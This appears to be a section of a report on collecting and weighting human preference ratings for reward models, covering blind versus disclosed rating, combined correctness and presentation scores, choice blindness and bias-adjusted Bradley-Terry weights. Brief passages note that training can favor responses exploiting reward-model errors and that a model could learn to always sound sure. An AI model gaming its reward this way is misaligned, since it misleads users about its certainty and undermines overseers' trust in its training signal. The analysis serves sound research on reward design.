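Asking raters separate questions does not guarantee independent answers. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers marked irrelevant responses as less factual. Having different people score correctness and clarity would be safer, but it costs more.

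Developers also have to decide how to combine the scores. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) used language models to label legal answers for correctness, completeness and faithfulness to the sources, then converted the labels into preferences using a hierarchy. A developer could use a strict hierarchy, ranking responses by correctness and using tone only to break ties.

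### One question, two rewards

In a blind-then-disclosed design, raters can judge presentation before they learn the answer and correctness afterward. For example, they could rate how clearly the Jupiter and Mercury responses are written, then learn that Jupiter is the planet with the shortest day and rate whether each response is correct.

| Stage | What raters see | What they record | Result | Use |
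|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the responses | The question | Their own answer and how sure they are | 30 answer "Jupiter" | Estimating what raters know and how hard the question is for them |
| Blind rating | Both responses | Which is better presented, and which they believe | 80 prefer Mercury's presentation and 65 believe it | Training a presentation reward, and measuring how convincing the error is |
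| Disclosed rating | A note that Jupiter turns once in about ten hours and Mercury in about 59 days | Whether each response is correct, and any false steps | 95 mark only Jupiter correct and 5 only Mercury | Training a correctness reward |

The software should save each stage before it shows the next. Otherwise, raters could revise their blind judgments after reading the note, and hindsight would affect those too.

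A developer could then train two models. The first predicts c, the probability that raters who have seen the reference answer will mark a response correct. The second predicts s, a presentation score from 0 to 1. The simplest way to combine them is to add them, for example as c + 2s if presentation is to count heavily. Another is to multiply:

reward = c × (1 + 2s)

The table adds a third response, which gives the right answer with a good explanation.

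| Response | c | s | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Jupiter." | 0.95 | 0.2 | 1.35 | 1.33 |
| Mercury, with its misleading reason | 0.05 | 0.8 | 1.65 | 0.13 |
| Jupiter, with its rotation time | 0.95 | 0.8 | 2.55 | 2.47 |

If the developer adds the correctness and presentation scores, the well-presented wrong answer scores higher than the correct one-word answer. Multiplying the scores prevents this because good presentation then adds almost nothing to a wrong answer's total. The correct full explanation still scores higher than the one-word answer.

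Multiplying the scores can discourage hedging, though. If blind raters think "I think it's Jupiter" is less well presented than "It's Jupiter", the hedge lowers the reward for a right answer and makes almost no difference when the answer is wrong. The model would then earn the most reward by always sounding sure. To prevent this, the developer could leave expressions of doubt out of the presentation score and reward them separately by comparing stated confidence with correctness, as Damani and colleagues do.

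The correctness model could also misjudge new responses, and training would favor responses that exploit its mistakes. Giving the model a reference answer should help when one exists, but the model could then favor responses that resemble the reference but are wrong.

### Can the second rating be trusted?

Some raters will change their minds between stages for reasons unrelated to the answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of responses twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices or receiving any new information. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when the first preference had been strong and 58.6% when it had been slight.

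Ratings also depend on the question raters are asked. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 people score responses one at a time and also compare them in pairs. The preferences implied by a person's scores exactly matched their direct choices only 60% of the time, although many of the mismatches involved ties. If the question or scale changes when raters are shown the reference answer, developers can't attribute every change in the ratings to that answer.

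A control group would help measure the effect of disclosure. Raters in this group would answer the same questions again after reading a note that doesn't reveal the answer. If 20% of those who first believed the Mercury response changed their minds, compared with 90% of those who saw the answer, disclosure would account for about 70 percentage points. Both groups would need the same delay between their first and second answers, because people remember a choice they made a minute ago better than one they made three days ago.

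Raters may also fail to notice when someone misreports their choice back to them. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this effect, known as choice blindness, with 50 people recruited online. Each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses and explained some of the choices. For four pairs, the explanation page presented the response the person had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants pointed out only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

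One participant had preferred a response explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, the participant praised the other response as "specific and accurate", although it called Lucifer a planet. But participants' explanations matched the response they had originally chosen more often (34.5% of cases) than the swapped one (21%). Most of the others were too vague to classify.

The 9% figure probably understates how many people noticed something, since it counts only those who said so on the page. When Wu also counts answers to a later questionnaire, 40% of participants showed some awareness. The study shows that asking raters to confirm or explain an earlier choice is a poor check on it. Because participants could not see both responses while explaining their choice, and Wu did not ask them to rate the pair again, it does not show that a second rating is worthless or that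 the first was arbitrary. Developers should use the saved rating instead of relying on memory, ask for reasons before disclosure and keep both responses on screen.

Errors in close comparisons are especially harmful. Wu also trained two small reward models on Anthropic's preference data after reversing 30% of the labels. When the reversed labels came from the pairs with the smallest difference in reward, the models learned almost nothing. Reversing the same number of labels on the clearest pairs did much less damage. People are also most likely to change their minds about close pairs, so a developer might keep a rating made with the answer disclosed only if the preference is strong or several raters agree.

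Consistent raters can still be wrong. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend repeating, rewording and reordering questions to test whether raters have stable preferences. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. But someone who firmly but mistakenly believes that Mercury has the shortest day would pass every such test. To detect mistaken beliefs, developers need some questions with known answers. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) tests AI judges this way, having them rate answers known to be right or wrong, both with and without the correct answer provided for reference.

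### Giving biased comparisons less weight

If developers have already collected biased ratings, they can try to reduce their influence. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, add a factor β to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(a rater prefers response 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r1 − r2)))

When β is 1, this is the usual formula. When β is close to 0, the choice is treated as nearly random, so it has little effect on the reward. Developers normally use one value for every comparison, but Horter and colleagues calculate a separate one for each:

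β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

D is a language model's estimate of the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply β falls. For their larger dataset, the researchers used k = 30 and θ = 0.4. A choice with D = 0.2 has a β of 0.998, while one with D = 0.6 has a β of 0.002. If the two rewards start out equal, three choices with D = 0.6 together have less than 1% of the influence of one choice with D = 0.2.

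D depends on both the question and the response the rater chose, so a rater who avoids a common error on a tricky question keeps almost full weight. When the researchers based β on the question alone, the benefit disappeared.

They tested the method on multiple-choice questions about 29 cognitive biases, such as the tendency to stick with a failing project because of the time or money already spent on it. Each question had an unbiased answer and a biased one. The researchers created the preference labels themselves and varied how many favored the biased answer. The table shows how often Mistral 7B gave the unbiased answer after training. Before training, it did so 42.4% of the time.

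| Biased to unbiased labels | Fixed β of 1 | β adjusted for each choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 to 1 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 to 1 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With a fixed β, the model learned the error in the majority of labels almost perfectly. Adjusting β let it learn from the minority of unbiased labels instead. The model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, hardly changed.

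The results depend heavily on how well the language model detects bias. For the 21 biases that it detected more than 85% of the time, the adjustment raised accuracy by over 80 points. For the four where it did little better than guessing, the gain was at most one point. The researchers also used 20 labeled examples of each bias to reverse the model's scores where it tended to be wrong, so the method still needs some correct answers.

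The method has a more basic limitation when raters don't know a fact. A judge can recognize faulty reasoning about probability from the response itself, but it has to know some astronomy to suspect that Mercury is the wrong choice. A developer could use a judge with that knowledge to label correctness directly. Horter and colleagues did not test hindsight bias either, which would be hard to detect from a single choice. A rater who rejects "I think it's Jupiter" may have found the doubt needless because they knew the answer, or may just have preferred the other response. Comparing blind and disclosed ratings could help separate these explanations.

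The adjustment also can't supply missing knowledge. It gives a suspicious choice less weight but does not reverse it, so if every rater chose Mercury, the data would still contain no evidence for Jupiter. *REALM* (2026) describes a related approach that estimates each annotator's reliability instead of the bias in each choice.

### When a program can judge correctness

When a program can fully test whether an answer is correct, human judgments of correctness add expense and mistakes but no useful information. If the program checks against a reference answer, that answer has to be right, and the program has to accept every valid way of expressing it, such as "the fifth planet from the Sun" for Jupiter. For code, the tests have to cover the cases that matter.

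A program that matches the answer "Jupiter" doesn't check the explanation if the user also asks why. It also can't check whether an explanation suits a ten-year-old or whether a warning is tactful.

When a simple program can't check the answers, an AI fact-checker can do some of the checking. Jain and colleagues built one that correctly judged 87.7% of the Gemini sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of unassisted people. But people were more accurate on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, about 15% of the total, scoring 71.3% to its 60.5%. Having people judge only those sentences and using the AI's verdicts for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%.

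This division works only if the fact-checker tends to be less confident when it is wrong. If it is confidently wrong about a common misconception, no person checks the sentence. To find out how often this happens, a developer could also send informed raters a random sample of the confident verdicts.

Automatic judges are weaker on matters of taste. Eldesokey and colleagues found that language models agreed fairly well with people on most questions about an image's contents, but much less on how attractive the image was. Questions of taste usually have no correct answer to show raters, and blind ratings from the people who will use the system may be the best evidence available.
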